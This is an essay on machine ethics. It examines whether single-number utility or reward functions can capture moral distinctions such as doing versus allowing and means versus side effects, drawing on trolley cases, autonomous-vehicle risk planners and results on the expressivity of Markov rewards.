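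Dividing by n makes a pedestrian's risk count for less when safe bystanders are nearby. If her risk is 0.01 and one other person is nearby, she adds 0.005 to the average. With nineteen others who are perfectly safe, she adds 0.0005. The penalty for arriving late hasn't changed, so her risk counts for a tenth as much against the passengers' time. The term for worst harm and the cap on acceptable risk still offer her some protection.

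To set the weights, Geisslinger asked 247 people nine questions like the choices above. He told them to judge as outsiders, behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Their answers gave weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm. He then ran planners with different weights through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others built to be dangerous. The selfish planner counted only the risk to its own vehicle, and the baseline counted no risk at all. The table gives the total harm from crashes, where 1 is the worst harm to one road user. "Vulnerable" means road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, who are also included in the column for others.

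| Planner | Own vehicle | Others | Vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined ("ethical") | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined planner caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish planner, but slightly more harm to its own vehicle. Harm to other motorists, calculated by subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the harm to all others, also rose from 3.16 to 4.23.

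The extra principles contributed little to the improvement. A planner that only minimised average risk did almost as well for vulnerable people, at 1.58 against 1.50, and did better overall. A difference of 0.08 over 2,000 scenarios is less than one moderate injury. Most of the improvement came from counting other people's risk at all, which a utilitarian would have recommended. The equality planner protected vulnerable people best, but mainly by adding harm to its own vehicle. The planner that considered only the worst harm, which the designers present as priority for the worst off, was worse for vulnerable people than even the selfish planner. It ignores probabilities, so it will accept a likely injury to avoid a very unlikely one that is slightly worse.

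The result also depends on the weights. When Geisslinger and colleagues tested equal weights earlier, they found lower peak risks for vulnerable people than under the selfish planner, but similar harm from actual crashes.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through a driver's blind spot, it may correctly estimate that the manoeuvre is safe, while the driver is unaware of the car. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This second objection seems mistaken, because the planner's harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in speed.

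In Tolksdorf and colleagues' own simulations of 683 scenarios, a planner that averaged the car's risk with the risk from other road users' perspectives raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with a planner that counted only the car's risk, but cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A planner that counted only the other road users' risk did worst overall. The researchers had to set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car, so the size of these gains depends partly on their assumptions.

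Neither of Geisslinger's simulations tested the responsibility term. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so only the car could act to avoid a crash. He also left out prior consent as a principle, because the planner chooses a new path ten times a second, which leaves no time to ask anyone. He suggests that people could consent to the principles and weights instead, but a cyclist who has never heard of the survey would not have consented to them.

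## Who acts and with what intention

An anonymous formula treats Marta and Yusuf as interchangeable, but a designer could replace it with one that gives each of them a separate weight. The program would then take account of how well each person fares under every plan, but it would still have no information about whether one person killed another or what the killer was trying to achieve. Two plans can differ in both respects and still leave everyone at the same level of welfare.

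### The same profile twice

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, gives a pair of hospital cases that match in this way. In the drug case, doctors are about to give one patient the whole supply of a scarce drug, which he needs to survive, when five others arrive who could each live on a fifth of the dose. Foot thinks the doctors should save the five. In the serum case, doctors can save several dangerously ill people, say five, only by killing someone and making a serum from his body. Most people think they must not. Suppose a calculator counts 10 for each person who lives and −10 for each who dies:

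| Option | The five | The one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug to the five | +50 | −10 | +40 |
| Give the drug to the one | −50 | +10 | −40 |
| Kill the one for a serum | +50 | −10 | +40 |
| Refuse to kill | −50 | +10 | −40 |

The calculator gives the drug to the five, and it also kills for the serum. The objection to this has four premises:

1. The calculator receives only welfare profiles, one for each option.
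2. Two choices can involve the same profiles but differ in who does the harm and why.
3. A function that receives the same input twice gives the same output twice.
4. Two such choices can differ in what it is permissible to do.

It follows that the calculator gives the wrong verdict in at least one case.

Premise 3 is part of what it means to be a function, and Foot's cases establish premise 2. Changing the formula to add up square roots or consider only the worst-off person makes no difference, because every such formula would receive the same profiles in both cases. Redefining welfare doesn't help either. A handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* suggests asking whether an objection to utilitarianism counts against hedonism, welfarism or consequentialism. This objection would work just as well if welfare consisted of satisfied preferences.

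The argument doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Foot that the doctors don't have to give the drug to the five. If they give it to the one, she argued, none of the five can say the doctors owed it to him, and the drug isn't wasted, so nobody is wronged. If she is right, the calculator is mistaken even about the drug, because it treats a permissible choice as the only right one. But she agreed that larger numbers are a good reason to help, so the doctors may still save the five, and the contrast with the serum case remains.

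A designer can deny premise 1 by giving the program more than welfare profiles. Otherwise she has to deny premise 4 and accept that if the doctors may withhold the drug, they may also kill for the serum. Whether that is believable depends on what could make the two choices differ. Four distinctions are easy to confuse with one another here: killing and letting die, harm as a means and harm as a side effect, one's own acts and other people's, and an intention and the motive behind it.

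### Means and side effects

The doctrine of double effect looks at the role that the death plays in the doctors' plan. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, it says that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker if he aims only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's version, from 1949, has four conditions:

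1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Many defenders add that the agent must look for less harmful alternatives. The demand for a serious reason prevents the doctrine from excusing every harm that people foresee but do not intend. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They wanted only the money and did not intend the deaths, but they were still murderers.

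The doctors who give the drug to five patients meet all the conditions. The sixth patient's death doesn't help the others, and if he recovered without the drug, everyone would be delighted. The serum plan doesn't meet the conditions because the doctors need a dead body. If their first injection didn't kill the man, they would have to give him another.

An expected-utility program can capture part of this difference. Suppose the sixth patient has a one-in-five chance of recovering without treatment. Giving the drug to the five then scores 50 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = +44, while the serum plan still scores +40, because the doctors have to make sure the man dies. Foot noticed that intended deaths tend to be more certain, but she thought this did not defend the doctrine, which claims that aiming at a death matters in itself. The four-point gap also disappears when the death is equally certain in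 both cases.

It can be hard to say whether a harm is part of a plan or a side effect. In one of Foot's examples, a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave traps a party of potholers behind him as floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite, and might claim that they intend only to blast him out of the cave and that his death is a side effect, since their plan would work just as well if he somehow survived. Foot finds this ridiculous, but she admits that defenders of double effect will have trouble saying how close a harm must be to the intended means before it counts as intended too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has clearly solved this problem.

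Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 that we should instead ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that harms him because involving him serves the agent's purpose. The potholers do, since their purpose is to move the man's body out of the way, so nobody has to measure how close the explosion is to his death. Quinn thought such involvement needed a larger benefit to justify it, but was not always wrong. His rule also covers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends, because he uses his own body as a means. People admire him, but would not admire someone who shoved him onto it. Consent therefore seems to matter as well as the victim's role.

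### Killing and letting die

Foot once thought the arguments for double effect were conclusive. She changed her mind partly because of a case in which doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they cannot move. His death would be of no use to them, so it is clearly a side effect. But Foot thinks this case differs from the drug case, and expects the patient's relatives would win if they sued the hospital.

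Foot explains the difference by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. The negative duties are generally stricter. Doctors who withhold the drug from one patient are choosing between two ways of helping, while doctors who release the fumes injure one person to help others. This also explains why sending poisoned food to a famine is worse than sending nothing, although she adds that there is surely something wrong with people who send nothing.

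She also describes a beggar whom people deliberately leave to starve because they want his body for medical research. If five people benefit in every case, the calculator gives all four plans a score of +40:

| Case | How the one dies | Role of the death | Foot's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Doctors let him die | Side effect | Permissible |
| Gas | Doctors kill him | Side effect | Wrong |
| Beggar | Others let him die | Means | Wrong |
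| Serum | Doctors kill him | Means | Wrong |

Of these two cases, double effect explains only the beggar case, and the distinction between killing and letting die explains only the gas case. Foot suggests that people presumably see the beggar's treatment as a breach of a negative duty, although nobody injures him. This looks like an attempt to save her theory. It is simpler to say that both distinctions matter, and Foot concedes that whether someone is being used may decide some cases.

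In Foot's original trolley case, the driver of a runaway tram must steer towards either five workers or one. He will kill somebody whatever he does, so Foot thinks he should kill as few as possible. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who can let the tram kill five people or turn it so that it kills one. Many people think the bystander may turn it, even though this means killing one person to avoid letting five die. Double effect can explain that verdict because the one death is a side effect. It can also explain why most people reject pushing somebody onto the track to stop the tram. But it also seems to permit a hospital to save five patients by making a gas whose fumes will kill another patient, which Foot thinks is wrong.

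The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that Thomson changed her mind in 2008 about whether a bystander may turn the tram onto a stranger. She imagined that the bystander could also turn it onto himself. Few people would do that, she argued, and someone who would not sacrifice himself may not sacrifice a stranger, just as he may not steal a wallet to give to charity. One reply is that although morality cannot demand such an extreme sacrifice, the reasons to reduce the number of deaths remain.

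Someone who still thinks the bystander may turn the tram can also think that killing is worse than letting die. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a case with five people on each track. A calculator scores the two options equally, and Jeremy would display both as right. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not turn the tram in this case, which suggests that killing needs a justification that letting die does not.

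James Rachels used a different pair of cases to argue that the distinction doesn't matter. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. They seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Quinn answered that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that unjustified acts can be equally bad. Police need less of a reason than other people to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an ordinary burglary. Shelly Kagan objected that Rachels's inference assumes each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount wherever it occurs, although a factor might matter in some situations and not in others. A designer who simply added a fixed penalty for killing would make the same assumption.

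The line between killing and letting die is also hard to draw in practice. A doctor who disconnects one patient from a respirator to save five others with it seems to let the first patient die. But someone who sees his enemy jump from a burning building and pulls away the firefighters' net seems to kill him. Both remove something that would have kept a person alive. According to Jeff McMahan, the difference depends on who provided the protection, whether it needs further effort to keep working, and whether it is already in operation. A program could not get any of this information from a welfare profile or from a sensor that recorded only the agents' movements.

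Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that the distinction between doing and allowing harm would make it hard to justify doing anything. An ordinary drive changes traffic, meetings and eventually who is born, so over the centuries it will almost certainly cause serious harm to someone. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, people should apparently do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that the stricter standard applies only when an act raises someone's risk of harm as judged beforehand. Judged that way, an ordinary drive slightly raises the risk to pedestrians, but not to any particular person in the distant future.

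### Other people's crimes

Someone may also have to decide whether to do harm to stop another person from doing worse. Foot imagines a tyrant who will torture five people unless we torture one. A calculator would torture the one, so anybody could make it do something terrible by credibly threatening something worse. A consequentialist designer can reply that a program known to refuse would attract fewer threats. This helps only if the tyrant knows about the policy and responds to it, and if the program sticks to it. A program that calculates afresh for each choice will give in once the tyrant has made the threat, because giving in then scores better.

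Bernard Williams gave the best-known examples of this kind. In the first, from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself, in which case the others will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept. At 10 points a life, accepting scores 190 − 10 = +180 and refusing scores −200.

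In the other example, George is a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. A colleague offers him work in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he turns it down, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A calculator would rank taking the job above refusing it, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

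Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George and probably right for Jim. But he denies that it is obvious even for Jim, and he objects mainly to how a utilitarian reaches it. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility. He objects that this treats Pedro as a mere link in a causal chain that begins with Jim, when Pedro has intentions of his own and Jim would not make him shoot anybody by refusing.

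George's case shows what Williams means by integrity. People build their lives around commitments, such as a cause or a person they love. The calculation includes the satisfaction George gets from opposing these weapons, but only as one satisfaction among everybody else's. Williams argues that it would be absurd to expect him to give up such a conviction whenever other people's projects change the total. That would turn him into a channel between everyone's desires and the best outcome, and his actions would no longer come from what he believes.

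Utilitarians often reply that George's distress also counts against taking the job. Williams answers that this treats George's objection as an unpleasant feeling, when it is a judgement that the work is wrong. If taking the job has the best results before anyone counts his guilt, a utilitarian must regard the guilt as a mistake and has little reason to give it much weight. But a critic can fairly ask why George's commitments should count for more than the people whom the weapons might kill. Appealing to integrity is not enough to answer this, because Pedro may be just as committed to his work as George is to peace.

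Jim's case also differs from the serum case in a way that doesn't depend on integrity. The captive Jim shoots would have died anyway, so accepting the offer leaves nobody worse off, whereas the man the doctors kill for a serum would otherwise have lived. Foot makes a similar point about a version of the cave case in which the fat man will drown with the others. She thinks it reasonable to use the dynamite there, since he will die anyway and using it will save someone.

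Kamm points out that how a reason against harming people applies to machines depends on the basis for that reason. If killing wrongs a victim because of his standing as a person, it wrongs him just as much when a machine does it. But a reason based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine that has no experiences. A rescue robot that diverts a tram has no convictions to betray, so Williams's argument about integrity does not apply to it. The argument does apply to an adviser like Jeremy, because George would have to live with the job.

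### Motive, intention and permissibility

John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* that someone who saves a drowning man does the right thing, whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. His motive affects how we judge his character, not whether the act is right. This need not conflict with premise 4, because a motive is not the same as an intention. In a footnote, Mill considers a tyrant who pulls an enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. He says that this rescue is only the first step of a far worse act, and that the morality of an action depends on what the agent intends to do. Mill had no special concern with who does the harm.

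An example in Reibetanz (1998), *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, separates motive from intention. A surgeon lets five patients die when he could have saved them by killing a sixth for his organs. He later admits he would hardly have hesitated to kill the man, but he wanted a promotion and a senior colleague who believed in double effect was watching. His motive reflects badly on him, but it hardly means he should have killed the patient.

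The surgeon poses a problem for double effect if the doctrine requires him to act for a sufficiently serious reason. A promotion is not a good enough reason to let five people die, so he would act wrongly whether he spared the man or killed him. Defenders can say that a good enough reason only has to exist, even if he doesn't act on it. But if his own reasons don't affect what he may do, it is less clear why his intentions should.

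Thomson and Scanlon think that intentions don't determine whether an act is permissible. Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She says it would be very odd to reply that it depends on what he would be intending. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. On Scanlon's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a bad intention can show what is wrong with someone's reasoning, but it cannot make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

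A defender of double effect can answer that an intention also governs what the pilot does next. If the hospital has moved, a pilot who wants to kill the children will look for it, while one who wants to destroy the factory will fly home. This is a good reason to consider intentions when deciding whom to trust with a bomber. Thomson can still reply that pursuing the children is a separate act, and that even if it is wrong, dropping the first bomb on the factory may not be.

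Even if Thomson and Scanlon are right about intention, the argument against the calculator still holds. Thomson thinks a surgeon may not kill one patient to provide organs for five, and she can explain this by the patient's rights without mentioning the surgeon's intention. If so, a program has to determine who would kill whom, which is usually easier than determining what somebody intends.

### Whether the intuitions are reliable

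A utilitarian can deny premise 4 and say that the doctors should kill for the serum, but she then has to explain why almost everyone disagrees. Peter Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that for most of human history people could kill each other only at close range, so humans evolved a strong emotional aversion to close-range violence. Killing someone by flipping a switch is too recent to trigger that aversion, which would explain why people object more to pushing a man in front of a tram than to diverting the tram towards him. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether someone kills by an ancient method or a modern one.

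Joshua Greene's experiments provide some evidence for this. In a 2001 brain-imaging study, he and his colleagues found more activity in regions associated with emotion when people considered close-range dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save others. In later experiments, about a third of participants approved of pushing the man, while about six in ten approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. His death is a means to saving the others in both versions, so physical force must account for much of the difference.

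But around four in ten still disapproved of the trapdoor. Nor can force explain the judgement about the gas, where the fumes reach the victim from another room and the doctors never touch him. A surgeon could also kill for the serum by pressing a button. The philosopher Selim Berker objects more generally that brain scans alone cannot show that physical force is morally irrelevant. Singer and Greene have to make that judgement themselves, and most people would agree with it without seeing a scan.

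An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky poses another challenge. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, 72 per cent chose the certain rescue. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number of deaths, as 400 for certain or a two-in-three chance of 600, only 22 per cent chose the certain option. People seem to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. If killing looks like a loss and letting die looks like a missed gain, the difference between them might also be a result of wording.

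Kamm replies with a case in which everyone stands to lose. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for an anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach the town, and he will arrive in time only if he runs over a healthy man who is blocking the road. Running the man over still seems wrong, even though the five also have lives to lose. This shows that the distinction between losses and missed gains cannot explain the whole difference, although wording may still influence doubtful cases such as the respirator.

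Quinn also gave a reason for the distinction that doesn't rest only on reactions to cases. If others may injure or kill someone whenever they would gain more than he would lose, his own say never settles what happens to his body. He is safe only when the totals happen to favour him, so his body in effect belongs to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn doesn't show why this particular right should take priority over others. Fiona Woollard answers that people's bodies belong to them only if they are protected both from harm by others and from an unlimited duty to use their bodies for others' benefit. They therefore need both a rule against doing harm and some freedom to allow it. A utilitarian can reply that dying of a curable disease also takes away control of one's body. But she still has to answer Quinn and Woollard's argument, and an account of how human emotions evolved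 doesn't answer it.

### What people judge by

Psychologists have tested what these judgements depend on, whether or not they are correct. In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), Fiery Cushman gave people different versions of short stories. In one story, Jenny is welding with a partner in a sculpture class, and the versions vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she expects to, and whether she does. Participants relied mainly on her beliefs and desires to judge whether she had acted wrongly, but gave more weight to the actual injury when judging how much blame or punishment she deserved.

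An expected-utility program accounts for beliefs because it uses the probability of a burn, not what happens later. It doesn't represent desires about the burn. If Jenny hopes to hurt her partner and a classmate merely accepts the same risk, the program gives both welds the same score, whereas Cushman's participants tended to judge Jenny more harshly.

Other experiments suggest that moral judgement also affects how people describe an act. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone diverts a tram onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. Readers may say that this person intended the worker's death, but deny that someone who diverts the same tram to save five people did. Cushman and colleagues found that moral judgement also influences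 whether people describe behaviour as doing or allowing. If people call a death "intended" because they already think the act wrong, the intention cannot explain why it is wrong.

One way to avoid this is to ask whether the plan would still succeed if the victim escaped. The wildflower would survive even if the worker jumped clear, so his death is a side effect, even though the choice is outrageous. The serum plan would fail if its victim escaped, so the harm is a means. Applying this test requires no moral judgement, but it gives the wrong answer about the man in the cave.

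Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray offer a broader theory, which Aliman and Kester use in their proposal for ethical utility functions. It holds that people judge an act by comparing it with a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. The more closely the act seems to match, the more immoral they judge it. Norm violations and negative feelings also contribute. As evidence, Aliman and Kester cite a study in which the time people took to call an act immoral predicted the time they took to call it harmful. The theory fits Foot's cases well. In the serum case, a surgeon kills a man who cannot defend himself. In the drug case, the victim dies of an illness, and no one is clearly the agent.

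Critics such as Jonathan Haidt think harm is only one of several moral concerns. In interviews he and his colleagues published in 1993, many participants condemned acts the researchers had designed to be harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it. Schein and Gray reply that people who condemn such acts do perceive harm in them, perhaps to the dog or to the family's character. That may be true, but if any perceived harm counts, it is hard to imagine an immoral act that would refute the theory. The template still seems to describe central cases such as murder well.

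Aliman and Kester infer that a utility function must represent the agent, the act, the patient and the person judging to avoid violating people's ethical intuitions. This is reasonable advice for predicting which decisions people will accept, but a decision people accept isn't necessarily right. Williams describes a society in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a harmless minority very disagreeable. A strict utilitarian sum might favour removing the minority, since it counts that discomfort like any other. A program modelled on the majority's moral judgements could reach the same result, because many in the majority would sincerely see themselves as victims and the minority as the agents who harm them.

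## Whether a richer single number can restore what was left out

A calculator that receives only welfare profiles fails on Foot's hospital cases. A designer can give the program more facts and still have it return one number. She could label the plans that involve killing and subtract 100 points for each killing the doctors commit. Giving the scarce drug to the five would still score +40. Killing a man for the serum would drop from +40 to −60, below the −40 for refusing, so the program would choose refusing. On this view, the earlier calculators failed in the description step, and returning a single number did no harm.

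### Scoring whole histories

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts this reply in its most general form. His utility function scores a history, the whole sequence of actions a system has taken and observations it has received. He claims that a utility function can express any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of histories (a set whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). The proof gives history number k a weight of 1/2^k and defines a history's utility as the sum of the weights of all the histories ranked below it. If A ranks above B, A's sum includes every weight in B's sum plus the weight of B itself, so A gets the higher utility.

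The proof puts no limit on what the ranking takes into account. It could depend on promises, consent, or who attacked whom. In an example of Hibbard's, a robot police officer sees a hitman aim at a victim. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unhurt. Each step up that scale adds 0.4 to the value of the outcome for the victim and 0.1 for the hitman. The robot multiplies these values by the probabilities of the outcomes and shoots. If both men counted equally, at 0.25 a step, the same probabilities would favour holding fire:

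| Values | Shoot | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's | 0.764 | 0.360 |
| Both men count equally | 0.553 | 0.600 |

So a single number can reflect the difference between an attacker and his victim, provided that somebody has put it into the values.

Hibbard treats intention the same way. He argues that people know each other's intentions only from behaviour, including what they say and prepare, and that a history can contain all of this. A history would show the intention of doctors who write "repeat until dead" on the serum patient's chart, but it couldn't distinguish Cushman's welders if the one who hopes to burn her partner and the one who merely accepts the risk say and do exactly the same things. Hibbard could answer that other people couldn't tell them apart either.

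The theorem also assumes a ranking of histories. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^20 histories after ten steps, and nobody could rank them one by one. The ranking has to come from some general view about what matters, and the utilities then represent that ranking.

### Consequentialising

Philosophers call the general strategy consequentialising. Douglas Portmore proposes taking whatever a non-consequentialist theory treats as relevant to right and wrong and counting it as part of how good or bad an outcome is. Choosing the best outcome then gives the same verdicts as the original theory. Portmore thinks this works for every remotely plausible theory.

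The recipe needs an adjustment for Foot's tyrant, because a program that counts every torture equally will torture one person to prevent five tortures. To forbid torture even when it would prevent more torture, the ranking has to be agent-relative, meaning that it refers to the person acting, so that her own tortures count more heavily against an outcome than the tyrant's do. Sen proposed in the early 1980s that the value of a state of affairs can depend on who is evaluating it, and James Dreier argued in 1993 that consequentialists can accept such rankings. A designer could code an agent-relative ranking by counting only what the program itself does, but she would have to decide whether a thousand copies of the program are one agent or a thousand.

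Campbell Brown objected in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that if every theory can take this form, calling a theory consequentialist conveys nothing about it. He set out what a commitment to maximising the good requires, and showed that some theories violate each requirement:

- Everyone must share one ranking of outcomes. The ban on torture breaks this requirement.
- Every situation must contain at least one right option. A theory that allows true dilemmas, in which whatever one does is wrong, breaks it, since some option always has the highest score.
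- The verdicts in different situations must, in effect, fit a single ranking.

An example from Joe Horton shows how a theory can fail the last requirement. A building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can stay outside, lose both arms saving one child, or lose both arms saving both. Many people think she may stay outside, because the sacrifice is so great, but may not save only one child when the same sacrifice would save both. If she could reach only one child, however, either staying outside or saving that child would be permissible. For a maximiser, two options are both permissible only if they tie for the highest score. Staying outside would then tie with saving one child in the smaller choice and with saving both in the larger one. Saving one therefore ties with saving both, so a maximiser cannot count it as wrong.

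A consequentialiser can treat "saves one child when she could have saved two" as a different outcome from "saves the only child she could reach". With outcomes described this finely, a function can fit any set of verdicts by scoring every right act 1 and every wrong act 0. Brown's complaint about emptiness then seems fair. An engineer may not mind the emptiness, since a program with these scores would behave perfectly, but she could not use the function to work out which acts are right, because she would need to know that before writing the scores.

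### A score for acts as well as results

A more specific proposal is the function that Aliman and Kester use to score transitions. In place of the utilitarian U(s'), which depends only on the resulting state s', they write

U_x(s, a, s'),

where s is the starting state, a is the act, and x is the person who judges the change.

If the same people live and die in the drug and serum cases, the resulting state s' can be the same in both, but the act a differs, so the function can score them differently. The starting state can include the council's promise to Yusuf, or the fact that soldiers were about to shoot the captive whom Jim is asked to kill. The subscript x allows a surgeon and a patient to judge the same operation differently. The function has no separate term for intention, so a designer would have to write it into the act or the starting state.

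Aliman and Kester support the richer function with an argument from computer security that turns the objection from Foot's cases into a practical test. If a function ignores a fact that affects people's moral judgements, an attacker can look for two cases that differ only in that fact. The function will score both the same, so it will misjudge at least one by the standards of the society that wrote it. Adding the missing facts removes such errors but gives the attacker more inputs to falsify, and Aliman and Kester admit that an attacker could still fool the system's perception.

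The values would come from the public. Ideally, each person would watch a film or a virtual-reality simulation of a possible change and rate how desirable it is. Aliman and Kester acknowledge that this would not scale, so they suggest a shortcut. Society first agrees on a list of measurable factors and on a way to check the results, such as satisfaction with the system over time. Each person then chooses which factors count and how much. The total is

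U_total(s, a, s') = Σ_n Σ_i w_i^n f_i^n(C_i),

where C_i is a cluster of related factors, f_i^n is the curve that person n applies to it, and w_i^n is the weight she gives it. Each person's weights add up to 1. People would update their choices at regular intervals, as they do in elections, and a panel of experts could stand in for the whole public.

The outer sum brings back an old difficulty, because it ignores who gave each rating. Suppose the 101 residents of Marta's town rate the two lorry plans from 0 to 1. Her hundred neighbours give plan A, which sends the lorries down her lane, 0.6 and plan B 0.5. Marta gives them 0 and 1. Plan A wins by 60 to 51. Each rating can reflect who would suffer and what the council had promised, but the total would be the same if Marta and a neighbour swapped ratings. The total therefore doesn't record that the one person who objects is the one who would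 live with the lorries. Aliman and Kester also allow society to impose legal rules as constraints on the function, so even their proposal doesn't have to put everything into the score.

### A rule that puts one thing first

Saving enough lives can always outweigh a penalty for killing. With a penalty of 100 points, the program refuses to kill one man to save five, but it will kill him to save seven, because killing then scores 70 − 10 − 100 = −40 and refusing scores −60. Some theorists accept such a trade-off. Friedrich's *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) interprets deontology, the ethics of duty, as an extra term in an optimisation problem, with an adjustable parameter to shield the individual from expected utility.

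Someone who thinks that no number of lives can justify the killing needs a different rule, such as "fewest violations first, then most welfare". This is a lexical rule, so called because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. A single number can express it when the outcomes are certain. Let n be the number of violations and w the total welfare, and set

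score = −n + g(w),

where g rises with welfare but always stays between 0 and 1. One choice is g(w) = w / (w + 100), for welfare of zero or more. Since g can never rise by a whole point, no gain in welfare makes up for even one violation.

The formula no longer matches the rule once there is risk. Suppose a safe plan gives a total welfare of 100, and another plan gives 105 but has a 1 per cent chance of killing somebody, which violates the rule. The safe plan scores 0.500. The risky plan has an expected score of about 0.512 − 0.010 = 0.502, so the program chooses it. The program accepts a 1 per cent chance of a violation whenever g rises by more than 0.01. A lexical rule that compares expected violations first would choose the safe plan, because it has 0 expected violations and the risky plan has 0.01.

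Dividing g by 1,000 makes the program reject this gamble, but it would still accept a one-in-100,000 chance of a violation for the same gain. No other choice of utilities avoids the problem, because the lexical rule breaks the continuity axiom behind expected utility. The economist Gérard Debreu published a stronger result in 1954, that no real-valued function of any kind represents a lexical order if both quantities can vary continuously. Suppose the first quantity is the risk of a violation and the second is welfare. At each level of risk, the function's values at low and high welfare would be the ends of an interval. The intervals for different risks could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more levels of risk than there are fractions, so no such function exists. The formula −n + g(w) avoided this only because violations come in whole numbers.

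A computer stores finitely many probabilities, so it could in principle give every pair of risk and welfare a single number that ranks it correctly. But those numbers would not be expected utilities, because the program could not calculate them by averaging over possible outcomes. Storing the two quantities separately and comparing them in turn would be simpler.

A defender of the single number can question whether anyone wants the strict rule. An ambulance service that followed it would keep every ambulance in the garage if driving carried a one-in-a-trillion chance of a violation and staying put carried none. Most people who believe in prohibitions would let the ambulances out, so −n + g(w) may describe their view better. But the prohibition then becomes a large penalty that other gains can outweigh, and the choice of g determines how easily. Dividing g by 1,000 leaves the ranking of outcomes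 unchanged when they are certain, but it changes which risks are worth taking. Hibbard extends his utilities from histories to gambles by averaging them, and he says this is enough "if we are satisfied to derive lottery preferences from outcome preferences". A designer who does this also chooses an attitude to risk, perhaps unintentionally.

### What a reward function can express

Designers of learning systems seldom write utilities for whole histories. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives the system a number at each step, and the system tries out actions to find a policy (an action for every state) that collects as much reward as possible. The reward function is usually Markov, meaning that the number depends only on the current step. According to the "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single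 reward signal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks. In one of their examples, a system with two states and two actions must take each action in exactly one state. A care home, for instance, might want exactly one of its two garden doors locked at night, because residents may not get out in a fire if both are locked, and a confused resident may wander off if both are open. A robot visits the north and south doors in turn, and its reward at each visit depends only on which door it is at and what it does there. The total reward from the north door is *a* if the robot locks it and *b* if it leaves it open. The corresponding totals for the south door are *c* and *d*.

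| | South locked | South open |
|---|---|---|
| North locked | a + c | a + d |
| North open | b + c | b + d |

The acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. If the designer rewards locking the north door and opening the south door, one acceptable policy earns the most and the other earns the least.

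Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward function could express. The problem therefore extends beyond a few contrived examples, although random sets may not resemble the tasks people assign.

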